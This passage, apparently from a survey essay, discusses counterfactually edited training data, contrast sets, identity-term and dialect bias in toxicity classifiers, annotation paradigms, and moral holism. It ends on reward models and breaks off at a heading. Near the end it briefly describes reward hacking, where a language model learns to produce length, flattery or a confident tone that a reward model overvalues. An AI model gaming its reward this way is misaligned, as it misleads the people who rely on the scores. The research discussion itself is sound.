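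For sentiment, the method can fairly be described as discovering what matters rather than deciding it, since most people agree on what makes a review favourable. Veitch and colleagues need an analyst to name an irrelevant Z, but here hundreds of workers who know English independently show what it takes to turn praise into complaint, and the researchers measure the result. However, the workers discover only what is relevant to the label in their instructions, which someone else wrote. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton open their paper by asking what makes a review positive, a loan applicant creditworthy and a job candidate qualified. Editors could answer the first question from their knowledge of the language, but an editor who had to make an unqualified candidate qualified would need to know, or decide, what the job requires.

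Even for sentiment, the workers agreed more on the resulting label than on which parts of a review had to change. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton compared the positions that two workers had changed in the same review, dividing the number that both changed by the number that either changed. This overlap averaged 25.5%, and ranged from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest.

The researchers also had to judge which of the words the classifiers relied on most were irrelevant. They list "even" and "minutes" among the seemingly irrelevant words, and write that workers never edited such words because they lack semantic relevance. Yet "even" is among the words that workers most often removed from unfavourable reviews, and in one of the paper's examples a worker inserted "or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes". In a phrase like "not even funny", "even" contributes to the complaint.

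### Experts who write their own tests

Edited texts can also be used for testing. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that the people who build a dataset edit some of its test examples themselves, because they know best what the dataset is supposed to measure. A *contrast set* is a small group of edited versions of one original example, called the pivot.

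Their definition starts from all the texts near the pivot *x*, together with their correct labels:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

where *d* measures the distance between two texts and ε sets how close they must be. A contrast set is any sample from this collection, usually one in which the new label y′ differs from the original. A classifier is *consistent* on a contrast set only if it labels every text in it correctly. In the reported results this includes the original.

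The formula doesn't specify the distance *d* or the correct labels. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues say that they rely on expert judgment to produce a text that is "similar but meaningfully different", so the experts determine both the distance and the sampling. The experts also decide which label is correct.

Researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The drop in score ranged from 4.6 points, on a dataset of arguments for and against various claims, to 25.7 points, on one that requires arithmetic about a passage. On IMDb reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and it labeled every text correctly in 77.8% of the sets. On four datasets, researchers who had not written the edits also took the test, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, which suggests that the models' scores did not fall simply because the edited texts were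 harder.

The grammar results show why consistency is useful. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A grammar program got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues infer that it mostly followed a fixed preference for the verb or the noun, whatever came after the preposition. An ordinary test set would be unlikely to reveal this because it would rarely include both sentences.

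The experts' authority over the label is hardly controversial for grammar, but it is less secure elsewhere. When one expert reversed a favourable review of a collection of short films, "It is rich" became "It is low budgeted". A low-budget film can be excellent, so a stricter editor might have called that change unnecessary, or even said that budget is a feature a sentiment classifier should ignore. Another difficult case is BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, each with a passage from Wikipedia. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues acknowledge that it has no clear set of "intended phenomena". The questions have right answers, but nobody designed them to test anything in particular, so the editors had to choose which distinctions to test.

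In CheckList, a testing method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, the tester writes down how each edit should affect the prediction before running the classifier. An *invariance test* is a stress test that uses an edit that should leave the prediction unchanged, such as replacing one city with another in a message to an airline. In a *directional test*, the tester states which way the prediction may move. Adding an insult to the message, for instance, should not make its predicted sentiment more favourable. Replacing "please bear with us" with "stop asking" would be an invariance test for a classifier that predicts whether a message is factually correct, but a directional test for one that predicts whether it is fit to send.

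### How often should an edit change the label?

Gardner and colleagues returned to edited data in *Competency Problems*, where they asked when edits can remove a word's bias. They define two quantities for each feature. The first, e, is the probability that an edit adds the feature where it was missing or removes it where it was present. The second, s, is the *edit sensitivity*, the probability that the label changed, given that the edited text contains the feature. They prove that a feature is uninformative in the edited texts exactly when one of three conditions holds:

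r = 0, or s = 1/2, or e = 1.

Here r is the rejection probability from their model of biased data collection. The first condition means that the original data had no bias for that feature, so there was nothing to correct. The third would require editors to add every word to every text that lacked it and delete it from every text that had it, which makes no sense for language. Only the second remains, and it requires that an edit change the label half the time.

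This seems to contradict Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, whose workers changed the label every time. But Gardner and colleagues' result concerns the edited texts alone. Consider again a word that editors never touch, and suppose that edits flip either label with the same probability s. If the word's original share under some label is *p*, its share among the edited texts is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s.

For "horror", with 80% of its original occurrences in unfavourable reviews, the results are as follows.

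| Edit sensitivity | Unfavourable share, edited reviews | Unfavourable share, both pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 65% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% |

If the sensitivity is 1, the edited reviews are as skewed as the originals but in the opposite direction, so pooling the two sets balances them. If the sensitivity is one half, the edited reviews are balanced on their own, but the pool is still skewed. Whether "horror" counts as an artifact therefore depends on which collection we examine.

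Gardner and colleagues measured sensitivity in two of the contrast sets and found a median over words of 0.43 for BoolQ and 1.00 for IMDb. As the proposition predicts, almost none of the words in the edited BoolQ questions had a detectable correlation with the answer, though many had in the originals. The edited IMDb reviews had about as many biased words as the originals. By the reasoning above, these biased words would be a defect in a set of edited reviews used alone, but not in a training set that also contained the originals.

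The proof assumes that each feature's presence, chance of being edited and sensitivity are all independent, across every pair of features. Gardner and colleagues write that no human editing of language could realistically satisfy this, and treat the result as a guideline. An editor who wants to reverse a review, for example, picks "amazing" rather than "pizza" because changing "amazing" will reverse it. Editors express their judgment about which words are relevant through this dependence between the word they choose and the change in label. Gardner and colleagues recommend keeping label changes unrelated to which features editors change, which fits their wish to treat all words alike, but an editor who followed this advice perfectly would no longer be telling us which words matter.

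### Relevant features that the edits miss

The reply about refunds contained a relevant fact that the editor had no reason to change. Joshi and He (2021) argue in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that this happens often and that it harms classifiers. In their example, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something." A worker can produce a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". A classifier trained only on that pair will learn that the verb predicts the label and that "two" doesn't, even though changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction.

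Joshi and He first study this in a simple linear model with relevant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every dataset, and spurious ones, whose relation varies. If editors change all the relevant features, the best classifier on the pooled data ignores the spurious ones, as intended. If editors change only some, it also ignores the relevant features they left unedited. Joshi and He measure how much of the relevant signal the edits cover using the squared size of the edited features' average values, scaled so that all the relevant features together total 1. Below about 0.77, training on the edited data gives a larger error than training on the originals alone. This figure depends on their assumptions about variances and test data, so it is not an estimate for real text.

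For a more realistic test, they sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and their 700 edits of one type. They compared this with training on 1,400 unedited pairs.

| Training data | Tested on word substitutions | Tested on insertions | Tested on changes in negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Word substitutions | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
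| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one kind of edit helped models handle that kind of change but hurt them on the others. Edits from a broader category, in which workers replaced whole phrases, generalized better. When Joshi and He used more types of edit without adding examples, accuracy on MNLI rose. They conclude that the edits need to be more varied, and that collecting more of them in the same way may not be enough. On MNLI, training on edited data worked better than training on the same amount of unedited data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples.

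Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, had already reached a similar conclusion using all 8,300 pairs. RoBERTa trained on them did no better on MNLI than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, though it did better than with the 1,700 originals alone. One likely reason is that five versions of a sentence pair vary less than five different pairs, and the augmented set had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences. Huang, Liu and Bowman reason that if editing a pair takes a worker as long as writing a new one, editing has no obvious advantage for training. They still recommend editing for building tests.

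In one of their tests, every hypothesis ends with the phrase "and false is not true", which adds a negation word without changing the correct label. Classifiers trained on the augmented data did worse on this test than those trained on the 1,700 originals. Joshi and He found the same, with 49.6% accuracy after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on unedited data. They also found a likely cause, which is that contradiction was already the most common label for hypotheses with a negation word, and the edits increased its share. The tables in Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's paper list "no" among the words workers most often inserted when they turned an entailment into a contradiction, a shortcut SNLI's original writers had also taken with "nobody".

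So an editing policy can make a feature look either more or less informative. Both effects are unplanned results of the edits that workers found convenient when they had a few minutes to change a label.

### The case for the workers' edits

The main defence is by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They begin with a model in which a label depends on one feature, x₁, while a second feature, x₂, merely shares a common cause with the first. For film reviews, x₁ might be the strength of the praise and x₂ the amount of romance. If a statistician can measure x₁ exactly, a linear regression gives x₂ no weight. If the measurement of x₁ contains random error with variance *v*, some of the weight moves to x₂. In the simplest case, where every coefficient and every other variance is 1, the weights are

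3/(3 + 2v) for x₁ and v/(3 + 2v) for x₂.

With *v* = 0 the weights on praise and genre are 1 and 0, and with *v* = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2. As the error grows without limit, they approach 0 and 0.5. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues suggest that a neural network detects praise imperfectly, which acts like measurement error and leads the network to rely on genre too. If an editor changes the praise but not the genre, genre is no longer correlated with the label, so it gets no weight however poorly the network measures praise. They also offer an anti-causal reading, in which the editor imagines the review that the same person would have written with the opposite opinion.

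They could test this account. If the words that workers edited are like x₁, replacing them with random words in the training data should lower accuracy more on new kinds of text than on familiar ones. Replacing the unedited words should lower it less there, or even raise it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they replaced all the edited words or all the unedited words in film reviews.

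| Classifier and words replaced | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, edited words | −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM, unedited words | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT, edited words | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT, unedited words | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The prediction holds well for sentiment, especially as most reviews have many more unedited than edited words. It did not hold when an automatic method chose the important words based on a classifier's attention. Programs that rewrote reviews with the opposite sentiment also produced worse training data than the workers did. BERT scored 83.3% on Amazon reviews when trained on the workers' revisions, 78.4% when trained on those from the best of four such programs, and 80.0% when trained on the same number of unedited reviews.

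These results are good evidence that the words workers changed express sentiment in many settings. Joshi and He accept that, and describe their own findings as a complement. Their complaint is about relevant words that workers did not change. The model of x₁ and x₂ can't represent those words, because it has only one relevant feature and the editor always changes it. The difference between tasks may also explain some of the dispute. To reverse the sentiment of a long positive review, a worker has to change most of the praise, since leftover compliments would make the new version incoherent. Reversing an inference label often takes only one word, so workers who follow the instruction to avoid unnecessary changes leave more of the relevant features unchanged than they do in reviews.

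Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues also concede that a link between genre and sentiment in book reviews might hold for audiobooks but not for kitchen appliances. Unlearning the link would not help a classifier on audiobook reviews.

### When language models write the edits

Language models can now write such edits much faster than workers can. Researchers often judge the results by the *label flip rate*, the share of edits that change the text's label, which requires a person or a model to label the edited text. Ravuru and Srivastava used a second language model to check that edits had preserved a label. In *Truth or Twist* (2025), Wang, Nguyen and colleagues examined how well language models judge these labels. They had five models edit news stories, film reviews and SNLI pairs, then compared the labels given by 15 judge models with those given by 90 people.

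Even the best judge differed from the people by about 23 percentage points on average. Judges from a different model family than the editor, with no special training on the dataset, came closest overall. Judges trained on the dataset were the most accurate on its ordinary texts but among the worst at matching people on edited ones. A classifier that has learned a dataset's patterns may still apply them to texts that were edited to break those patterns.

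The judges also erred in different directions. People thought that every sampled SNLI edit had changed the label, while the judges accepted 14 to 62 percentage points fewer. For film reviews, people accepted only 42% to 73% of the edits, depending on the editor and the method, and the judges usually accepted more. A developer who relied on such a judge would discard good inference pairs and train on reviews whose new labels most readers would reject. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found that the judges that agreed more with people also produced more useful training labels, and they conclude that a fully automatic process is probably inadequate.

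Later systems have concentrated on raising the flip rate. In *iFlip* (2026), a language model revises its edit over several rounds of feedback. Averaged over the paper's experiments, this method nearly doubled the flip rate of methods that make a single attempt. That is a real gain if the new labels are right. But when a model decides what counts as a flip, repeated revision can also produce texts that the model counts as flipped but a human reader would not.

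When people label edited texts, someone still has to decide which label to use if they disagree. The 90 participants in Wang, Nguyen and colleagues' study agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When no label had a majority, the researchers chose one themselves. The labels were for the topic of a news story, the sentiment of a review and the logical relation between two sentences, and most disagreements about each probably came from careless reading or unclear edits. Researchers have collected similar edits for sexism, hate speech and the answers that reward models score. In these tasks, two careful readers can understand an edited text in the same way and still label it differently.

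## Which changes should alter a label such as toxic, sexist or wrong?

People often disagree about whether a comment is toxic because they have different standards for how to talk to each other. But research on toxicity classifiers began with a mistake that almost everyone recognizes as one.

### "I am a gay man"

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied classifiers trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters had labelled a comment toxic if they thought it a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make you leave a discussion". The first versions gave very high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", because the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic.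 If the training data had the same share, then

P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

A comment containing the word was therefore toxic about 58% of the time, six times the usual rate. The same calculation for "heterosexual" gives about 6%. The classifier had learned a real pattern in how commenters used the first word.

Dixon and colleagues call the result *unintended bias*. They point out that every classifier is biased by design. A toxicity classifier, for example, should give toxic comments higher scores. The bias is a fault when the classifier reacts to something its designers did not intend, such as the gender of the people a comment mentions. They state this judgment of relevance openly, and they hand-picked the 51 identity terms they examined. They distinguish this bias from unfairness, which depends on how a site uses the scores. If a site deletes high-scoring comments,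 the bias harms people who write about being gay. If moderators review high-scoring comments first and then publish them, those comments may appear sooner than others.

To correct the bias, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which are almost never toxic. For each of the most affected terms, they added enough passages containing it to lower the share labelled toxic to the overall share for texts of similar length. This resembles Gardner and colleagues' balancing, but it applies only to words that someone has already judged irrelevant. They then tested the classifiers on 77,000 sentences made from templates such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything". The variation in false alarms between groups fell by 29%, while adding random passages did not reduce it. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

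The problem lasted for some years. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) found that a later version of *Perspective*, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's sister company Jigsaw, had less of this bias but still had some. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), researchers used Perspective to score text written by a language model. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the passages Perspective flagged, compared with 0.7% of all passages. One of the researchers read 50 passages as a rough check and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. Because an expert reader found a third of the passages unclear, the classifier's exact error rate remained unknown.

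### Swaps that should change the answer

Dixon and colleagues' templates treat every group alike, so "I hate all [group]" is toxic whichever group fills the gap. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turn this idea into a requirement for ordinary comments. Let f(x) be the toxicity score of a comment x, and let x′ be the same comment with one identity term swapped for another. They require

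|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every such swap, where ε is a small tolerance. This is a simple form of counterfactual invariance in which only the identity terms change. Swapping "Christians" for "Jews" in "Christians go to church" leaves "church" in place, although a real change of religion would probably change it too.

The table shows the scores that three of their classifiers gave to one pair of sentences. For the second classifier, a single marker replaced every identity term on a preset list. Training penalized the third whenever a swap changed its output.

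| Sentence | No correction | Terms replaced by a marker | Penalty for differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Both corrections meet the requirement, but the marker does so by making a harmless remark about straight people look toxic as well, so equal scores can still be wrong.

The requirement suits this pair because hardly anyone would call either sentence toxic. Garg and colleagues contrast the pair with "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People on internet forums often use "gay" as an insult but don't use "straight" as one, so the first sentence is arguably more likely to be toxic. Garg and colleagues call such pairs *asymmetric counterfactuals* and say the requirement should not apply to them. If the correct labels differ, a classifier that gives both sentences the same score will mislabel one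 of them, whatever the cutoff.

Whether the two sentences differ in toxicity depends on what the label is for. A moderator who only wants to stop users from insulting one another might allow both, because neither is aimed at another user. A moderator who wants gay users to feel welcome would probably flag the first. The raters' definition doesn't settle this, because whether a comment is likely to make "you" leave a discussion may depend on who you are. Garg and colleagues say the size and direction of the asymmetry vary with the task and the cultural sensitivities of the people it serves.

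Since nobody can list every exception, they use a rule of thumb. If a comment is toxic only because it attacks a particular group, most swaps will make it harmless, so they concentrate on non-toxic comments, where a swap should seldom change the label. They acknowledge that the rule fails for "black power", which a swap can turn into "white power". It also relies on the raters having labelled the original comment correctly.

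Exempting toxic comments from the penalty didn't work in practice. When Garg and colleagues applied it only to non-toxic comments, the average gap between the scores of *toxic* comments and their swapped versions still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The classifier had learned to represent all the identity terms in nearly the same way, so it could no longer tell them apart where the difference mattered. When they applied a strong penalty to all comments, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the uncorrected one had caught, and one of the researchers judged 27 of these to be asymmetric. It also caught 20 that the uncorrected one had missed, none of them asymmetric. Overall performance, the usual measure of quality, would not have revealed this loss because it was almost the same for every method.

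### Dialect, and what raters knew about the writer

A dialect is harder for a program to search for than a single word such as "gay", because it is spread across spelling, grammar and vocabulary. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African American English (AAE), a dialect that is common among African Americans but not unique to them. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in AAE, in two collections that crowdworkers had labelled. The estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection, of about 25,000 tweets, and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other, of about 100,000.

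A classifier trained on the first collection mislabeled 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive tweets in "white-aligned" English. These are errors even by the workers' labels, so we can object to them without settling any dispute about what is offensive.

It is harder to say whether the workers' labels were wrong. Sap and colleagues report that Perspective rated "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although speakers of AAE understand the first as harmless. They assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and say in a footnote that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms about profanity. On that assumption, the correlations must come from how researchers collected the tweets, how workers labelled them, or both. The researchers who built the first collection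 began with 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech, and these may have picked up different kinds of tweet from different dialects.

Sap and colleagues tested whether information about dialect or race changed workers' judgments by asking new workers to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweets. A second group also saw the estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the writer's race. A third group considered the writer's likely race. All three groups said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for the AAE tweets.

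| Question | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Likely race considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Sap and colleagues compared average ratings, counting "maybe" as half a "yes". All the reductions were statistically significant except the effect of dialect information on what workers personally found offensive.

Every group saw the same tweets, so the extra information probably explains the lower ratings. Sap and colleagues see this as a way to reduce bias. They have a good case if the first group misunderstood the dialect, because learning that "his ass" can simply mean "him" corrects a mistake about English. But they also acknowledge that some workers may have wanted not to seem prejudiced, and so could have changed their answers without understanding the tweets any better. About three quarters of the workers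 described themselves as White. A platform that wanted to predict how its users would react to a tweet without the extra information might prefer the first group's ratings.

Whether a word is offensive can also depend on who uses it. Sap and colleagues give the example of "queer", which the community it once disparaged has reclaimed but which can still offend when outsiders use it. If we change only the writer's identity, the two texts in the counterfactual pair may be identical but need different labels, so a classifier that sees only the text can't get both right.

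### Edits that make group words count for more

Dixon and colleagues wanted classifiers to give less weight to identity terms, but some researchers working on hate speech and sexism detection treat the same words as central to the label. Hate speech usually has to target a protected group, so naming the group can be necessary for the label, as in Balkir and colleagues' work on words for women and Muslims. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) call gender words and identity terms "core features" of sexism and hate speech in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. They tested whether training on edited texts, which helps classifiers learn such features, also leads to more false alarms.

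They trained BERT classifiers on original texts alone or on a mixture of original and edited texts. For sexism, a quarter of the mixture was sexist texts that crowdworkers had edited to be non-sexist. For hate speech, about half the mixture was edited. They tested the classifiers on tweets from other sources that contained gender words or identity terms, and on HateCheck, a set of short test cases designed to expose mistakes. For sexism, they used only the HateCheck cases about women.

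| Task and test set | False alarms, originals only | False alarms, with edits | Missed cases, originals only | Missed cases, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

In three of the four rows, the edits led to fewer missed cases but more false alarms. The editing policy is a likely cause. Suppose an editor changes "Women can't drive" to "My neighbours can't drive". The word "women" occurs only in the sexist version, so a classifier may learn to treat it as a sign of sexism. It might then flag "Women here keep hearing that they can't drive", which is a complaint about sexism. Editors of film reviews left the word "horror" alone, which had the opposite effect of making it look irrelevant.

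The bottom row supports this explanation. More than half the hate speech edits changed words expressing emotion, and the classifier trained on them correctly accepted sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Sen and colleagues also trained separate classifiers on different kinds of edit. On HateCheck, those trained on edits to gender and identity words raised the most false alarms. For hate speech, training on a mixture of edits reduced false alarms without lowering overall performance. The ranking of edit types was less clear on the tweets.

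Whether the edits improved the sexism classifier depends on how we weigh its mistakes. The test set had 1,178 sexist tweets and 1,046 others. With edited training data, the classifier caught about 365 more of the sexist tweets but wrongly flagged about 220 more of the others. Sen and colleagues say they focus on false alarms for normative reasons, because moderation can silence people who report or protest against abuse. Someone more worried about the abuse itself could prefer the classifier trained on edited data.

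### One written standard or many opinions

In all these studies, raters had to decide how far to rely on their own opinions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset builders should make this choice for them. In *prescriptive* annotation, everyone applies one written standard, such as a platform's content policy. In *descriptive* annotation, everyone gives their own view and the dataset serves as a survey of opinion. Röttger and colleagues consider neither better in general, but think most datasets fall between the two and serve neither purpose well.

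They tested the difference by having 60 crowdworkers label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Twenty answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another 20 were told to set their feelings aside and apply detailed guidelines. The last 20, like the second group, judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, but they had only a short definition and no instruction to set their feelings aside. The definition described hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it.

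| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Röttger and colleagues chose tweets that had divided earlier annotators two to one, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary tweets. Still, annotators given the short definition agreed no more than those asked for their personal opinions, which suggests that people fill the gaps in a brief standard with their own views. The guidelines and the instruction to be objective got people to apply the same standard, but their agreement can't show that the standard was good.

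The word "spurious" means something different in each paradigm. A feature is spurious under a prescriptive standard if the label never depends on it when annotators apply the standard correctly. For example, the group a post attacks is relevant under the short definition above. A prescriptive standard puts the judgment about relevance in writing, so people can dispute it. The written judgment will always be incomplete, because no guidelines cover every possible post.

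In descriptive annotation there is no single correct label, so the intended label has to be the spread of opinion in some population. A feature is spurious if changing it would leave that spread unchanged. Suppose 95 of 100 people call a post hateful, and only 60 do after an edit. The majority label is the same, so a dataset that records only majorities would make the edited feature look irrelevant, even though at least 35 people changed their answers.

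For the same tweets, dialect could be relevant under one paradigm and spurious under the other. If most users of a platform find AAE more offensive than the same message in another dialect, dialect is relevant to a classifier that predicts their opinions. If the platform's guidelines require annotators to read each dialect as its own speakers do, a classifier that penalizes AAE relies on a spurious feature.

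Descriptive annotation replaces the question of which posts are hateful with a factual question about what people think, but someone must still choose whom to survey and what to ask. In Sap and colleagues' first group, 42.5% of answers were "yes" when the question was about anyone, and 26.9% when it was about the worker. Röttger and colleagues say a representative spread of opinion may require dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post, while most of the datasets they reviewed had five or fewer.

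Someone writing down a standard for a label may not have a complete one in mind. Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories*, give the example of a person who defines a sandwich as two slices of bread with meat in between, but who may decide, when asked about grilled cheese, that any filling will do. Their tool, Mocha, shows people near-identical texts for which a language model suggests different labels, then asks them to accept or reject the suggestions. The 18 participants in a laboratory study labelled texts more efficiently and reported that they understood the data and the classifier better. This is a promising way to find gaps in a standard for evaluative labels, although the suggested labels might also influence the standard people end up with.

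### Promises, threats and the label "wrong"

Philosophers have long debated whether a complete standard for the label "wrong" is possible, because each added detail can change the judgment. Most people would see nothing wrong with "I told my brother he couldn't borrow my car on Saturday." If the speaker had promised him the car, most would call it wrong, unless the brother had obtained the promise by threatening violence.

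| Had the speaker promised? | Had the brother used threats? | Label for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Not wrong |
| No | Yes | Not wrong |
| Yes | No | Wrong |
| Yes | Yes | Not wrong |

Adding the threat changes the label in the second pair of rows but not in the first. In each pair, the added words mean the same thing and the brother behaves equally badly.

Jonathan Dancy, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, would expect this. He defends *holism* about reasons, the view that a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. Holism also applies to reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you also believe you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. The same encyclopedia's *Moral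 Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives a moral example, in which a remark's being funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason either way.

Dancy also distinguishes reasons from *enabling conditions*. The promise is a reason to lend the car. The absence of threats enables the promise to be a reason, but it is not a further reason to lend the car, since a person doesn't owe someone a car just because that person has never threatened them.

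Edited texts can't show this difference. In the third row of the table, removing the promise and adding a threat both change "wrong" to "not wrong". The label is "wrong" only when there is a promise *and* no threat, and this rule treats the two conditions the same way. A classifier can follow it without information about which condition is the reason, so the distinction may not matter for predicting labels. But it matters for deciding what is spurious, because a person who looked only for reasons might dismiss threats as irrelevant to whether someone should lend a car, and a classifier that ignored threats would get the last row wrong.

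Dancy compares knowing a moral concept to knowing a word such as "and". Competent speakers can use "and" in both "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", and he thinks they do this without starting from a core meaning. He does not discuss text classifiers, but the comparison extends to Gardner and colleagues' argument about "amazing". Context can reverse what "amazing" suggests about a film, just as it can remove the obligation to keep a promise. If we balanced a set of moral scenarios by Gardner and colleagues' rule, breaking a promise would be wrong in only half the scenarios where it happened.

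That would be a good test of whether a program notices threats, but it would be a strange way to describe promising. Holists can accept that some considerations count a certain way by default. Pain, for example, is bad unless something explains why it isn't. This is close to Schwartz and Stanovsky's view that words have fallback meanings. In both cases, a sensible reader relies on the default until the context gives a reason not to.

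*Generalists*, who think that morality rests on principles, can reply that the real reason in the car example is the whole combination of a promise and the absence of threats, which counts in the same way everywhere. Dancy answers that such a combination only guarantees that it contains a reason. Generalists can also accept holism but deny that it rules out principles, since the ways in which reasons depend on context may themselves follow rules, such as the one in the table above.

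Language gives some support to this second reply. In Eisenstein's artificial language, "isn't" always reverses the adjective, but someone who saw only how often it occurs with each label might think its effect unpredictable. Similarly, people can see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical even though grammar has rules. So a feature may follow a fixed principle even if its effect on the label changes with context.

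If the generalists are right, a careful enough author could in principle write complete guidelines for labelling actions as wrong, whereas if Dancy is right, annotators will always need judgment that the guidelines don't contain. Neither view makes relevance a matter of taste, since people on both sides usually think that moral judgments can amount to knowledge. But the comparison with words is limited, because competent speakers seldom disagree about what "isn't delicious" means, while people who fully understand a moral scenario may still disagree about whether an excuse is good enough.

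Even a reason that always counts against an action need not have a fixed correlation with the label "wrong". In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) argues that some principles are hard not to see as invariant, such as that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. But other reasons may outweigh the suffering, so the action may not be wrong overall. In a collection of scenarios about vets, most of the actions that hurt an animal might help it recover. A classifier trained on that collection could learn that causing pain is a sign that an action is *not* wrong, although the pain counts against the action in every scenario.

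## How do builders of reward models decide which features should not count?

People can also disagree about whether an answer is "helpful", and developers who train language models have to turn that label into a number. They do this with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to give each answer a score *s*, usually so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

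An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons between them. The developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. If the reward model overvalues some feature, the language model learns to produce more of it, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Features that are often overvalued include length, formatting such as bulleted lists, flattery and a confident tone.

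Searching preference data for such features also turns up less obvious cases. Ravuru and Srivastava applied their method to RewardBench2, a set of answers for testing reward models. Length and formatting dominated one part of it, but in the safety part the strongest feature was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. If a user asks for help with a crime, refusing probably makes the answer right, but the apology may not matter.

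### Too long or too short

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them among the best available, on school maths problems, where an answer can be longer without being any less correct. Each problem had three answers: a wrong one (184 words on average), a correct one (171) and a wordier correct one (477). A reward model should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. An older model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer ones, trained on data their developers had selected to remove this preference, had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

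Calling this an overcorrection requires a standard. Fein and colleagues hold that length should make no difference to the score when correctness stays the same, though their "normative target is not global length neutrality". They also rank direct answers against hedged ones, which begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a direct wrong one. Few people would object to this ranking for questions with a known answer. Yet all five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged.

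### Measuring the effect of a feature

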